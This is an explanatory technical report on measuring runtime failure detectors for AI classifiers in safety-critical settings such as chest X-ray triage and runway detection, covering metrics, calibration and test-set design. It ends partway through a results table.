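# Detecting the failures of deployed AI systems in safety-critical tasks, and how to measure that detection

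## What a failure detector does

A failure detector is a component that checks each output of a deployed AI system and flags the ones likely to be wrong. Flagged outputs go to a person or another backup, and the rest go straight into use. Detectors are needed where nobody checks each output by hand and a wrong one can hurt someone, as when software reports on X-rays or finds the runway for a landing aircraft.

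Engineers call a failure detector a runtime monitor or a safety monitor. Machine-learning researchers use the terms misclassification detection, selective classification or reject option, depending on their subfield. Here, a *failure* is an output that is wrong by the standard set for the task, and a *silent failure* is a failure that the detector misses.

### Preventing failures and detecting them

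*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) separates two ways to keep silent failures rare. The first is prevention, which means building a model that makes fewer mistakes. Developers measure it by accuracy (the share of correct outputs on a test set) and robustness (how well accuracy holds up when the data change, such as with another camera, worse weather or a different hospital). The second is detection, which developers measure by how many of the model's remaining mistakes the detector catches before anyone acts on them.

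Engineers have long used failure detectors, but neural networks make detection harder. A conventional safety monitor checks quantities that sensors can measure, such as speed or position, against rules that experts have written. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that this does not work well for tasks like computer vision, because there is often no second way to work out what an image shows, and nobody can write a meaningful safety rule about the value of a single artificial neuron. Most detectors for neural networks therefore rely on statistical patterns in the input or in the numbers that the model computes while producing its answer.

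### One case through the system

A network might classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia or other abnormality. It first gives each X-ray a raw score for each class, say 2.0 for normal, 0.5 for pneumonia and −1.0 for other. A final layer, the *softmax*, turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three, which here gives 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The model outputs the class with the highest number, in this case "normal".

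The detector now needs a *confidence score*, a number attached to each output that should be higher for correct outputs than for failures. The simplest choice is the highest softmax number itself, 0.786 in this case. The detector compares it with a *threshold* that someone has fixed beforehand. If g(x) stands for the confidence score of case x and τ for the threshold, the whole rule is:

- accept the output if g(x) ≥ τ
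- flag it if g(x) < τ

With a threshold of 0.85, the detector flags this X-ray and a radiologist reads it. If the raw score for "normal" had been 4.0, the confidence score would have been 0.964, and the report would have gone out without a radiologist seeing the image. The *fallback* is whatever handles the flagged cases, such as a clinician, a driver, a safe stop or a second system.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, describe the same two stages, scoring and then thresholding. Separating them is useful because the score determines how well the detector can tell failures from correct outputs, whereas the threshold determines only how many cases it flags. Other detectors compute the score differently, for instance from the network's inner layers or from the disagreement among several networks, but keep the same thresholding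 rule.

### The same scheme in three settings

In medical triage, the AI system handles the easy cases alone and leaves the rest to doctors. Screening X-rays suit this because most show nothing wrong. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for the share of chest X-rays with a pathology. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, examine a workflow in which software reports the X-rays it classes as normal and radiologists report the others. The most worrying silent failure is a normal report on an X-ray that shows disease. Developers can set the threshold cautiously enough for the software to detect more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, but in the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, it then recognized only 28% to 67% of the normal ones, so radiologists would still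 have to report the rest. The workflow is not yet legal in the UK, where rules currently require a human to sign off every report, although one product, from the company Oxipit, has a European CE mark for it.

Dario and colleagues studied a network that draws a box around the runway in each image of a camera stream, with a monitor that accepts or rejects the image. They count an image as a failure if the network misses the runway or draws a box that does not overlap it closely enough. By that strict standard, the network without a monitor failed on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a second landing system, which estimates the aircraft's position from runway images. Its check is adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers have long tested their own signals for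 consistency and discarded faulty ones.

A language model's softmax layer gives probabilities for the next word or word fragment, not for the truth of a whole answer, so the confidence score has to come from somewhere else. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) measures how consistent the model's internal activations are and uses a threshold of 0.65. A wrong answer that scores 0.65 or more counts as a silent failure, and a correct answer that scores below 0.65 is labelled a "lucky guess". When the score is low, the system might refer the question to a human expert, search reliable documents, or give no answer.

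### A worked example

The following example, with round numbers chosen for illustration, will serve for the rest of the report. A model reads 10,000 chest X-rays and gets 500 of them wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. Detector A flags 1,000 of the 10,000 cases. Of those, 400 are failures and 600 are X-rays that the model had read correctly. Every case then falls into one of four groups:

| | Failure | Correct output | Total |
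|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Five measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Detector A |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | share of all failures that the detector flags | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | share of all correct outputs that the detector flags | 600 / 9,500 = 6.3% |
| Coverage | share of all cases that the detector accepts | 9,000 / 10,000 = 90% |
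| Selective risk | silent failures divided by accepted cases | 100 / 9,000 = 1.1% |
| Silent failure rate | silent failures divided by all cases | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |

Selective risk and the silent failure rate have the same numerator and are easy to confuse. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which calls the silent failure rate generalized risk, explains when to use each. Selective risk is the chance, here 1.1%, that a patient's report is wrong once the detector has accepted it. The silent failure rate applies to any patient who enters the system, before anyone knows whether the detector will flag the case. The two are close for detector A because it accepts most cases, but they differ more as coverage falls. A detector that accepted only 1,000 cases and let 50 failures through would have a selective risk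 of 5% and a silent failure rate of 0.5%.

Flagging 1,000 X-rays at random would catch about 50 of the 500 failures and leave about 450 among the 9,000 accepted. The selective risk would then be 5%, the same as the model's error rate with no detector. Detector A lowers it to 1.1% with the same number of flags. However, 600 of the 1,000 readings it flags are correct, and a radiologist must still review them.

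In this example, the silent failure rate is the model's error rate times the share of errors that the detector misses, or 5% × 20% = 1%. The hospital could halve this rate through prevention, by using a model that makes half as many errors, if the detector still caught 80% of them. It could also do so through detection, by keeping the same model and raising the detection rate to 90%. A better model's remaining errors may well be harder to spot, however, so the detector might catch less than 80% of them.

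All five measures depend on the threshold. To judge the confidence score by itself, researchers most often use the *failure AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means every correct output scores above every failure, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance.

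The four counts for detector A limit its failure AUROC to between about 0.75 and about 0.99. There are 500 × 9,500, or 4.75 million, ways to pair a failure with a correct output. In 400 × 8,900 of these pairs, about 75%, the failure lies below the threshold and the correct output above it, so the order is right. In 100 × 600 of them, about 1%, the order is wrong. In the remaining pairs, both outputs lie on the same side of the threshold, so the counts don't show their order. Two other summaries, AURC and AUGRC, average the selective risk and the silent failure rate, respectively, over all levels of coverage.

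Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two chest X-ray models at three sites. They looked at the findings that each model had called positive, many of them wrongly, and used the distance between the model's score and its decision threshold as the confidence score. The failure AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.69, not much better than chance.

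### Origins

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer predates modern neural networks. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, described it in a 1957 paper on machines that read printed characters from bank checks. Agrawala reprinted the paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), and the computer vision bibliography VisionBib, in its section *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, lists it as the first to introduce rejection into classification.

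Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it. He assigned a penalty to each outcome, with the largest for a misreading and the smallest for a correct reading, and noted that undetected errors were usually the most serious concern. He then proved that, when all misreadings carry the same penalty, the best possible rule is to accept the most probable character if its probability, given the signal, reaches a fixed threshold, and to reject otherwise. This is the same rule as in the X-ray example. However, Chow's proof assumes that the designer knows the true statistics of the characters and the noise, and he conceded that realistic estimates of the noise are hard to get.

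Character recognition systems continued to use rejection. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson (1992) compared two rejection methods at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most current work starts from the version in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest softmax probability as the confidence score and tested it on images, text and speech.

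Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the softmax score is misleading if read as a probability. A network trained on handwritten digits gave its wrong answers an average "probability" of 86%, and it gave images of pure random noise an average of 91%. Yet its correct answers tended to score higher still, so the failure AUROC on the digits was 0.97. On a harder task, sorting small photographs into 100 classes, the AUROC was 0.87. Scores can therefore be far too high overall and still rank most failures below most correct outputs, and a threshold depends only on that ranking.

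### When the data change

The noise images are an extreme case of *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish shifts that keep the same set of categories from shifts that introduce new ones. A network that has learned to tell apes from bears can still classify an unfamiliar breed of ape correctly, but any answer it gives for a photograph of a meerkat is a failure, because neither category is right.

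Moving a model to another hospital is a milder shift, but it can still severely degrade performance. Chapagai and colleagues trained their models on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States and set a cutoff score for each finding, above which the model would report it as present. One model detected 42% of the X-rays with edema (fluid in the lungs) from the NIH, but only one of 121 (0.8%) from Stanford Hospital. The model still usually ranked X-rays with edema above those without it, but its scores were lower overall at Stanford, so the cutoff chosen at the NIH was too high. Detection of some other findings improved with the move.

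A failure detector's threshold is a cutoff of the same kind, and there is little reason to expect it to transfer better to new data. Changing the network design doesn't easily fix this either. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several designs across public X-ray collections and found that all of them did well on the collection they were trained on and consistently worse on others. The size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the network design.

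## Why accuracy does not show whether failures will be caught

Two detectors can perform very differently on the same model, even though its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the hospital in the worked example tries a second detector, B, on its X-ray model. B also flags 1,000 of the 10,000 X-rays, but only 100 of those are failures, about twice as many as random flagging would catch. The other 400 failures go out as finished reports.

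Now suppose the hospital buys a newer model with an accuracy of 96%. Its detector flags 1,000 cases as well, and catches 100 of the model's 400 failures.

| | 95% model, detector A | 95% model, detector B | 96% model, own detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Failures flagged | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Silent failures | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| False alarm rate | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
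| Coverage | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 1.1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |

A hospital that looked only at accuracy would choose the newer model and send out three times as many wrong reports as it would with the older model and detector A. To send out as few, the newer model's detector would have to catch 300 of the 400 failures instead of 100. If the detector still missed three quarters of failures, the newer model would need an accuracy of about 98.7% to do the same.

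The detection rate alone is not enough either, so a test of a detector has to count false alarms as well as missed failures. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor so strict that it warns on every input. The network it monitors is safe, but the system performs badly. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) treats the evaluation of monitors as a separate question.

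### Accuracy and detection in real models

The figures above are invented, so they show only that accuracy and detection can vary independently. The medical imaging study by Bernhardt and colleagues provides evidence from real models, although it was designed to compare confidence scores. The researchers tested nine scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, organs in abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The baseline was the simplest score, the highest softmax number. Others averaged the outputs of several networks or used a network's inner layers.

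Better accuracy is easy to mistake for better detection in such a comparison, so Bernhardt and colleagues kept the network design and training method the same wherever a score allowed it. Some earlier studies had given the baseline a differently trained network. Bernhardt and colleagues also judged the scores by failure AUROC and by the share of failures a detector misses at a 20% false alarm rate, rather than by selective risk, which falls when a model makes fewer mistakes even if the detector is no better.

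None of the other eight scores beat the softmax baseline consistently. The scores could detect some failures, with a failure AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a false alarm rate of 20% they still missed a very high share of failures on most datasets. Results also varied between datasets. TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class, did well on several datasets but fell clearly behind on the kidney cells and the pneumonia X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison for six of the nine scores on two other network designs, and again no score beat the baseline consistently. In a broader benchmark, FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues also found the softmax baseline hard to beat.

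An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, three in this study. The ensemble raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.1% on the CT scans, from 83.8% to 85.3% on the colon tissue and from 66.3% to 68.2% on the kidney cells, but it did not consistently improve the detection of the remaining failures. A hospital that switched to an ensemble for its accuracy therefore could not assume that failure detection would improve too.

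Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) rated ensembles more highly than some other studies have. In *What classifiers know what they don't?*, they compared eight methods of measuring uncertainty on a large collection of photographs and ranked ensembles among the two best. But their test also included photographs from classes that the networks had never seen, and detecting those is a different task from finding mistakes on familiar kinds of image.

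The largest comparison of accuracy and detection uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, with the highest softmax number as the confidence score. The failure AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.03, where 1 means that both measures rank the networks in the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means no relation.

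Within a single family of networks, accuracy was often strongly correlated with how well networks ranked their own failures, but the direction varied. More accurate networks tended to rank their failures better among 31 ViT networks (a correlation of 0.84) but worse among 28 XCiT networks (−0.68). A developer who picks the most accurate network in a family may therefore improve or worsen failure detection, depending on the family.

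EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but some of its wrong answers have such high confidence scores that no threshold brings the accuracy of its accepted outputs above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM stays above 95% at any threshold that accepts fewer than half of the images. A user who needs 95% accuracy and can send the rejected images to a person could therefore use ViT-B/32-SAM but not EfficientNet-V2-XL.

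In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) found that such defects are often easy to repair. They changed only the formula for the confidence score in 84 ImageNet networks, including EfficientNet-V2-XL. Their best formula subtracts the average from the raw scores, divides the results by their overall size, and takes the largest. For the X-ray with raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the average is 0.5, which leaves 1.5, 0 and −1.5. One measure of overall size is the square root of the sum of the squares, here about 2.12, so the new confidence score is 1.5 / 2.12, or 0.71. Cattelan and Silva replaced the square with whatever power worked best on a set of labelled images.

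Changing the formula considerably improved 58 of the 84 networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL could now reach 98% accuracy on the 55% of images with the highest scores. After the change, ranking the networks by AURC (the average selective risk over all levels of coverage) gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

A developer who repairs the confidence score still cannot go by accuracy alone, because only measuring detection on labelled cases shows whether a network needs the repair and whether the repair worked. The other 26 networks gained nothing worthwhile from it, and on one of them, VGG16, several of the alternative scores made detection worse. After the repair, accuracy does give some information about detection. Part of its agreement with AURC arises because a network that makes fewer mistakes gets a better AURC even if its confidence score ranks them no better, but Cattelan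 and Silva corrected for this and still found that the more accurate networks tended to be better at ranking their failures. The study used everyday photographs, so it is uncertain whether the same repair would work on medical images.

### Calibration

Developers often report how well *calibrated* a model is, and it is tempting to treat this as evidence about failure detection. A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, developers sort the outputs into bins by confidence score and find the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs:

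ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

Bernhardt and colleagues used a simulation to show why good failure detection does not require a low ECE. In the simulation, two models give identical answers to 10,000 cases. Each case has its own probability p, between 0 and 1, of being answered correctly. One model uses p as its confidence score and has an ECE of 0.02. The other is overconfident and uses 0.9 + 0.1p. Its average score is about 0.95, but only half of its answers are correct, so its ECE is 0.45.

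Both models had a failure AUROC of 0.82, because their scores ranked the cases in the same order. A threshold of 0.95 on the overconfident model flags the same cases as a threshold of 0.5 on the calibrated one.

A low ECE does not guarantee good detection either. Galil and colleagues describe an imaginary model that predicts share prices with 95% accuracy and gives every prediction a score of 0.95. Its calibration is perfect, but its failure AUROC is 0.5, because right and wrong predictions have the same score. Their contrasting example is a model that is right only 40% of the time but gives every correct prediction a score of 0.6 and every wrong one a score of 0.4. Its ECE is 0.4, which is very poor, yet an investor who acted only on scores above 0.5 would never act on a wrong prediction.

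Real models fall between these extremes. Across the 523 ImageNet networks, those with a lower ECE tended to have a higher failure AUROC, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.44. In the XCiT family, the relation reversed.

The most common method for improving calibration, *temperature scaling*, can also change how well a detector works. It divides all the raw scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can change the order of the cases when they are ranked by confidence. For example, without scaling, the X-ray with raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 has a confidence score of 0.786, and another with raw scores of 1.9, 0 and 0 has a confidence score of 0.770. With a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.950 and 0.957, so the second X-ray ranks higher. Bernhardt and colleagues write that temperature scaling has no effect on failure detection because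 it only rescales the outputs, but that is only guaranteed when there are two classes.

Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised failure AUROC for most networks but lowered it for some. Cattelan and Silva found that detection improved more when they chose the temperature to reduce AURC than when they chose it, as is usual, for calibration. Calibration still matters where people read the score as a probability, as with a weather forecast, but it has to be measured separately from detection.

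### Unfamiliar inputs

Another common substitute is to test *out-of-distribution detection*, a detector's ability to recognize inputs that differ from the training data. This assumes that a network does well on data like its training data and badly on anything else, so that finding the unfamiliar inputs would also find the failures.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this reasoning by asking how many failures a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. Nobody has built such a detector, but they could simulate one because they knew which images came from the ordinary test set. The simulated detector accepted every image from that set and flagged all others.

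They started from three standard image collections and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images, 27 in all. A third of these sets contained *novel* images, whose true class was not among the network's options. Another third contained ordinary test images, brightened, blurred or pixelated. The rest contained *adversarial* images, altered slightly to make the network fail. They ran every set through two networks, which gave 54 experiments.

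Novel images should suit such a detector best, because the network is always wrong about them. Even on these images, the median detection rate over 18 experiments was below 93%, so in at least half of the experiments a detector that was perfect at its own task missed more than 7% of the failures. All the failures it missed were mistakes on ordinary images. Detection rates were lower still for altered and adversarial images.

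The perfect detector also raised many false alarms on the altered and adversarial images, because the networks still classified many of those images correctly. In one of the paper's examples, increasing the brightness lowered a network's accuracy from about 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged all the brightened images would send four correct outputs to the fallback for every failure.

The detection rate in such a test depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test includes. Suppose the hospital's model receives its 10,000 ordinary X-rays, with 500 failures, and also 10,000 images of a kind absent from its training data, all of which it gets wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags all the new images and none of the X-rays, so it catches 10,000 of 10,500 failures, or 95%. If the test includes only 100 unfamiliar images, the same detector catches 100 of 600 failures, or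 17%. If it includes none, the detector catches no failures. Bernhardt and colleagues expect most inputs in most deployments to be of the familiar kind, so a high score on a test full of unfamiliar images can greatly overstate the share of failures a detector would catch in use.

Tests on unfamiliar inputs can also favour the wrong detector. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors on the same 54 combinations, first by how well they found unfamiliar images and then by how well they found failures, and the results differed. For instance, a detector called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of failures, but the share of unfamiliar images it caught did not stand out.

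Unfamiliar inputs still matter because they cause many failures. Guérin and colleagues recommend including them in the test data and counting how many wrong outputs the detector flags, whether the input was familiar or not.

### How engineers measure fault detection

Safety engineers have long measured fault detection separately from reliability. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses *diagnostic coverage*, which is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. If a controller has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and its self-tests detect 90 of them, its diagnostic coverage is 90%. Diagnostic coverage corresponds to a detection rate, not to coverage in the sense of the share of cases that a detector accepts.

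ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, defines diagnostic coverage in much the same way. According to *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro*, engineers estimate it from recognized industry failure rates, from statistics on tests or returned parts, or from expert judgement. The result feeds into two further measures, which Texas Instruments describes as the percentage coverage for detecting or preventing each of two types of fault:

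- *Single-point faults* lead directly to a dangerous situation because no safety mechanism covers them. The measure also counts *residual faults*, the ones that get past a mechanism meant to catch them.
- *Latent faults* do no harm alone but go unnoticed until another fault makes them dangerous. A broken safety mechanism is a typical case, because nothing goes wrong until the part that it protects fails too.

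The targets rise with the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which reflects how dangerous a malfunction would be. A chip that controls the steering will probably have to meet the strictest level, D, according to New Electronics' *Hardware progress*.

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |

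A manufacturer cannot meet these targets just by showing that a chip rarely fails. It also has to show what share of the possible faults are harmless or covered by a safety mechanism, including faults in the safety mechanisms themselves.

*Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) defines a similar measure for software. A *checker* is a second program that examines the main program's outputs and raises an alarm if one looks wrong. *Checker coverage* is the probability that the checker raises an alarm, given that the main program has failed. This is the same as the detection rate, which is 80% for detector A.

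### Where the hardware analogy breaks down

Popov and Strigini prove that a checker's coverage depends on which inputs arrive and which wrong outputs the main program produces, and that it cannot be defined without assuming a particular main program or range of programs. In principle, a change in the inputs or the wrong outputs can move coverage anywhere between 0% and 100%. Detector A's 80% therefore applies to one X-ray model and one mix of patients. A supplier that quotes the figure for a different model or hospital has to justify it again.

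This is less of a problem for random hardware faults, which the ISO 26262 measures address. Popov and Strigini give the example of cosmic rays, which can disturb a computer's memory or circuits. Engineers can expose the computer to stronger radiation of the same kind and count how many of the resulting faults its checks detect. The faults occur faster than in normal use, but there is no reason to expect a different mix of faults, so the estimated detection rate should also apply in normal use.

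Engineers can test a checker against design faults, such as programming errors, by inserting errors and counting how many it catches, but the real errors are unknown and may look nothing like the inserted ones. A neural network's failures are closer to design faults than to radiation damage. They result from the network's design and training, the same image will normally produce the same wrong answer every time, and no industry table lists their rates.

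Even with real failures to count, a plausible shortcut can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the hospital tests a detector separately on easy and difficult X-rays:

| | X-rays | Failures | Flagged failures | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 9,000 | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Difficult | 1,000 | 410 | 82 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 163 | 33% |

The detector catches only 33% of failures overall, because most of them occur on the difficult X-rays, where it is weak. Averaging the two detection rates by the share of easy and difficult X-rays would give 83%, since 90% of the X-rays are easy. Popov and Strigini warn against this kind of averaging in general terms, and note that it can make the detection rate look either too high or too low.

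A neural network's output is also harder to check. A checker can verify a square root by squaring it and comparing the result with the input, but detecting pneumonia has no such inverse.

Measuring coverage also requires assuming that every output is either right or wrong and that all failures are equally dangerous. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that neither assumption holds for many perception systems. A network that finds three of the four pedestrians in an image is partly right, and missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than missing one in the road.

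They showed the effect in a simulation of a car that brakes when its network detects a pedestrian ahead. A monitor could also stop the car if the camera image or the network's output looked faulty. Although the monitor flagged about three quarters of the images on which the network was wrong, with few false alarms, it prevented only half of the accidents. It also cut the car's driving time by 80%, because each alarm ended the drive.

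In hardware research, Schirmeier (2015) argues that coverage percentages are unfit for comparing programs and proposes comparing the estimated number of failures instead. The same caution applies to detection rates. A detector that catches 90% of 2,000 failures misses 200, twice as many as detector A misses when it catches 80% of 500. The model's error rate therefore still matters when the detector is tested separately.

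### Would a better model be enough?

A detector can matter less as models improve. Without one, every failure is silent, so the silent failure rate equals the model's error rate. A hospital that can tolerate one wrong report in 100 can do without a detector if its model makes one mistake in 200. But the hospital would still need evidence that the model performs as well on its own patients, and accuracy can fall quickly when conditions change. One of the networks that Cattelan and Silva tested was right on 81% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on only 68% after the mildest level of artificial corruption, such as blur or noise.

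A more accurate model can even increase the number of silent failures in a system that still relies on a detector. Suppose the hospital retrains its X-ray model, and the new version avoids 200 of the mistakes that detector A used to catch but makes 50 new ones that A misses. The model's failures fall from 500 to 350, and its accuracy rises from 95% to 96.5%. But silent failures rise from 100 to 150, and A's detection rate falls from 80% to 57%.

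In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a car with a machine-learning controller that drove and a separate safety monitor that triggered emergency action when it detected a hazard. They found that further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective. In some cases, the controller itself became safer while the car as a whole became less safe. A simulation cannot show how often this happens on real roads, but the result gives developers a reason to retest the monitor whenever they update the controller.

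### Would human review be enough?

A hospital could instead have a radiologist check every output. No case would then be accepted automatically, so there would be no silent failures in the strict sense. But this would save the radiologist little time, which defeats the purpose of automated triage. Reviewers also miss some mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues cite research on skin cancer diagnosis in which wrong AI predictions misled even experts.

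More often, the plan is for people to review only the flagged cases, so the detector limits how many failures they can catch. With detector B, the radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 have wrong reports. Even if the radiologist corrects all 100, the other 400 wrong reports still go out because nobody has looked at those X-rays.

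## Defining failure and building the test set

To measure a detector, developers run the AI system on cases with known answers and label each output as correct or as a failure. They then count how many of the failures the detector flags. The result depends on what they count as a failure and which cases they collect.

### Labelling failures

A classifier fails when its predicted class differs from the reference class, which an expert usually assigns. Many other outputs can be partly right, so developers have to choose how wrong an output must be to count as a failure.

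In segmentation, a model outlines an organ or a growth by marking the pixels that belong to it. Developers usually compare the result with an expert's outline by the *Dice score*:

Dice = 2 × pixels marked by both / (pixels marked by the model + pixels marked by the expert)

If the model and the expert each mark 1,000 pixels and have 500 in common, the Dice score is 0.5. A perfect match scores 1.

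*Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (Gupta and Singla, 2026) studied a network that outlines polyps (growths in the bowel) and counted a Dice score below 0.50 as a failure. Its detector has a second network outline the same polyp and uses the overlap between the two outlines as the confidence score. In one version, raising the Dice cut-off from 0.30 to 0.70 lowered the failure AUROC from 0.940 to 0.911, although neither network had changed. A higher cut-off also counts moderately wrong outlines as failures, and these are harder to tell from good ones.

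No single cut-off suits every task. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, consider a Dice cut-off reasonable if the application has a natural one, but note that it is hard to set when nobody knows how much experts differ. If two experts' outlines of the same organ typically reach a Dice score of only 0.85, a cut-off of 0.90 would count an expert's own outline as a failure. *Automated Identification of Failure Cases in Organ at Risk Segmentation* (2023), a small study of 20 CT scans, set separate cut-offs for each organ, using both the Dice score and a measure of how far apart the outlines being compared are.

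An object detector draws boxes instead of outlines. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and reference boxes divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one lies 20 pixels to the side of the other, the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. That passes the common cut-off of 0.5 but fails the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues chose for runways, because a landing system needs an accurate position. They also counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway or drew a spurious box anywhere. The network draws a box only when its confidence reaches a set threshold, so changing the threshold changes which images fail.

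### Missed people

The label can also focus on the objects that matter most for safety. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) called a photograph unsafe if an object detector missed at least one person in it, with an IoU cut-off of 0.5, and ignored every other kind of object.

They trained a failure detector on photographs with these labels. It compares numbers from inside the object detector with numbers from DINO, a general-purpose image network, and treats close agreement as a sign that the object detector has found everyone. They set the threshold on separate photographs so that the failure detector would flag 5% of the safe ones, then tested it on 2,693 more photographs.

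Without the failure detector, the object detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. In the photographs that the failure detector accepted, the object detector found 84.5% of the people. Both figures measure how many people the object detector found, not the failure detector's detection rate, which is the share of unsafe photographs it flags.

Three detectors of unfamiliar inputs barely helped, with 65.1% to 65.5% of people found, but they were trained only on safe photographs, so the comparison favoured the new method. A network that used the same failure labels but only the numbers from DINO reached 69.1%. Combining both networks but replacing the agreement measure with an ordinary classifier gave 83.7%, so the agreement measure added less than one percentage point.

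The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds, including bad weather, cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%.

### Failures of unequal severity

Zimmermann and colleagues concede that their all-or-nothing label may be too coarse. A photograph counts as a failure whether the object detector misses one person in a crowd of twenty or the only person in the road.

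A good detection rate can conceal the same problem. Suppose that in 400 of its 500 failures the X-ray model reports a healthy patient as ill, and in the other 100 it reports an ill patient as healthy. Detector A could reach its 80% detection rate by catching 380 of the failures on healthy patients and only 20 of those on ill patients. A hospital would learn this only if it labelled the two kinds of failure separately and calculated a detection rate for each.

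Where severity varies more gradually, an expert can grade each output as high, medium or low risk, an option Zenk and colleagues mention. They used a continuous scale instead, such as 1 minus the Dice score. In one of their examples, four outlines have risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the confidence scores of the last two hardly matters, because both outlines are about equally bad. Swapping those of the first two is worse, because a poor outline then has the highest confidence score. A measure based only on the order of the cases treats the two swaps as equal.

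### Which sources of failure to cover

A test set of ordinary cases shows how the detector handles ordinary mistakes, but it contains few or none of the failures that arise when conditions change. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested detectors on several sources of failure. Together with the unseen classes that Jaeger and colleagues included, they make a useful checklist:

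- **Ordinary cases** resemble the training data.
- **Corrupted images** are blurred, noisy, too bright or too dark.
- **Images from another site** come from a different hospital, scanner or collection.
- **Unseen subtypes** belong to a known class but look different from its training examples, such as a kind of malignant skin lesion that the training data lacked.
- **Unseen classes** have no correct answer among the model's options.

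The table gives the AURC (average selective risk, so lower is better) that Bungert and colleagues found for the softmax baseline.

| Source | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays | Lung nodules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary cases | 0.5% | 15.3% | 6.7% |
| Corrupted images | 0.9% | 18.6% | 8.2% |
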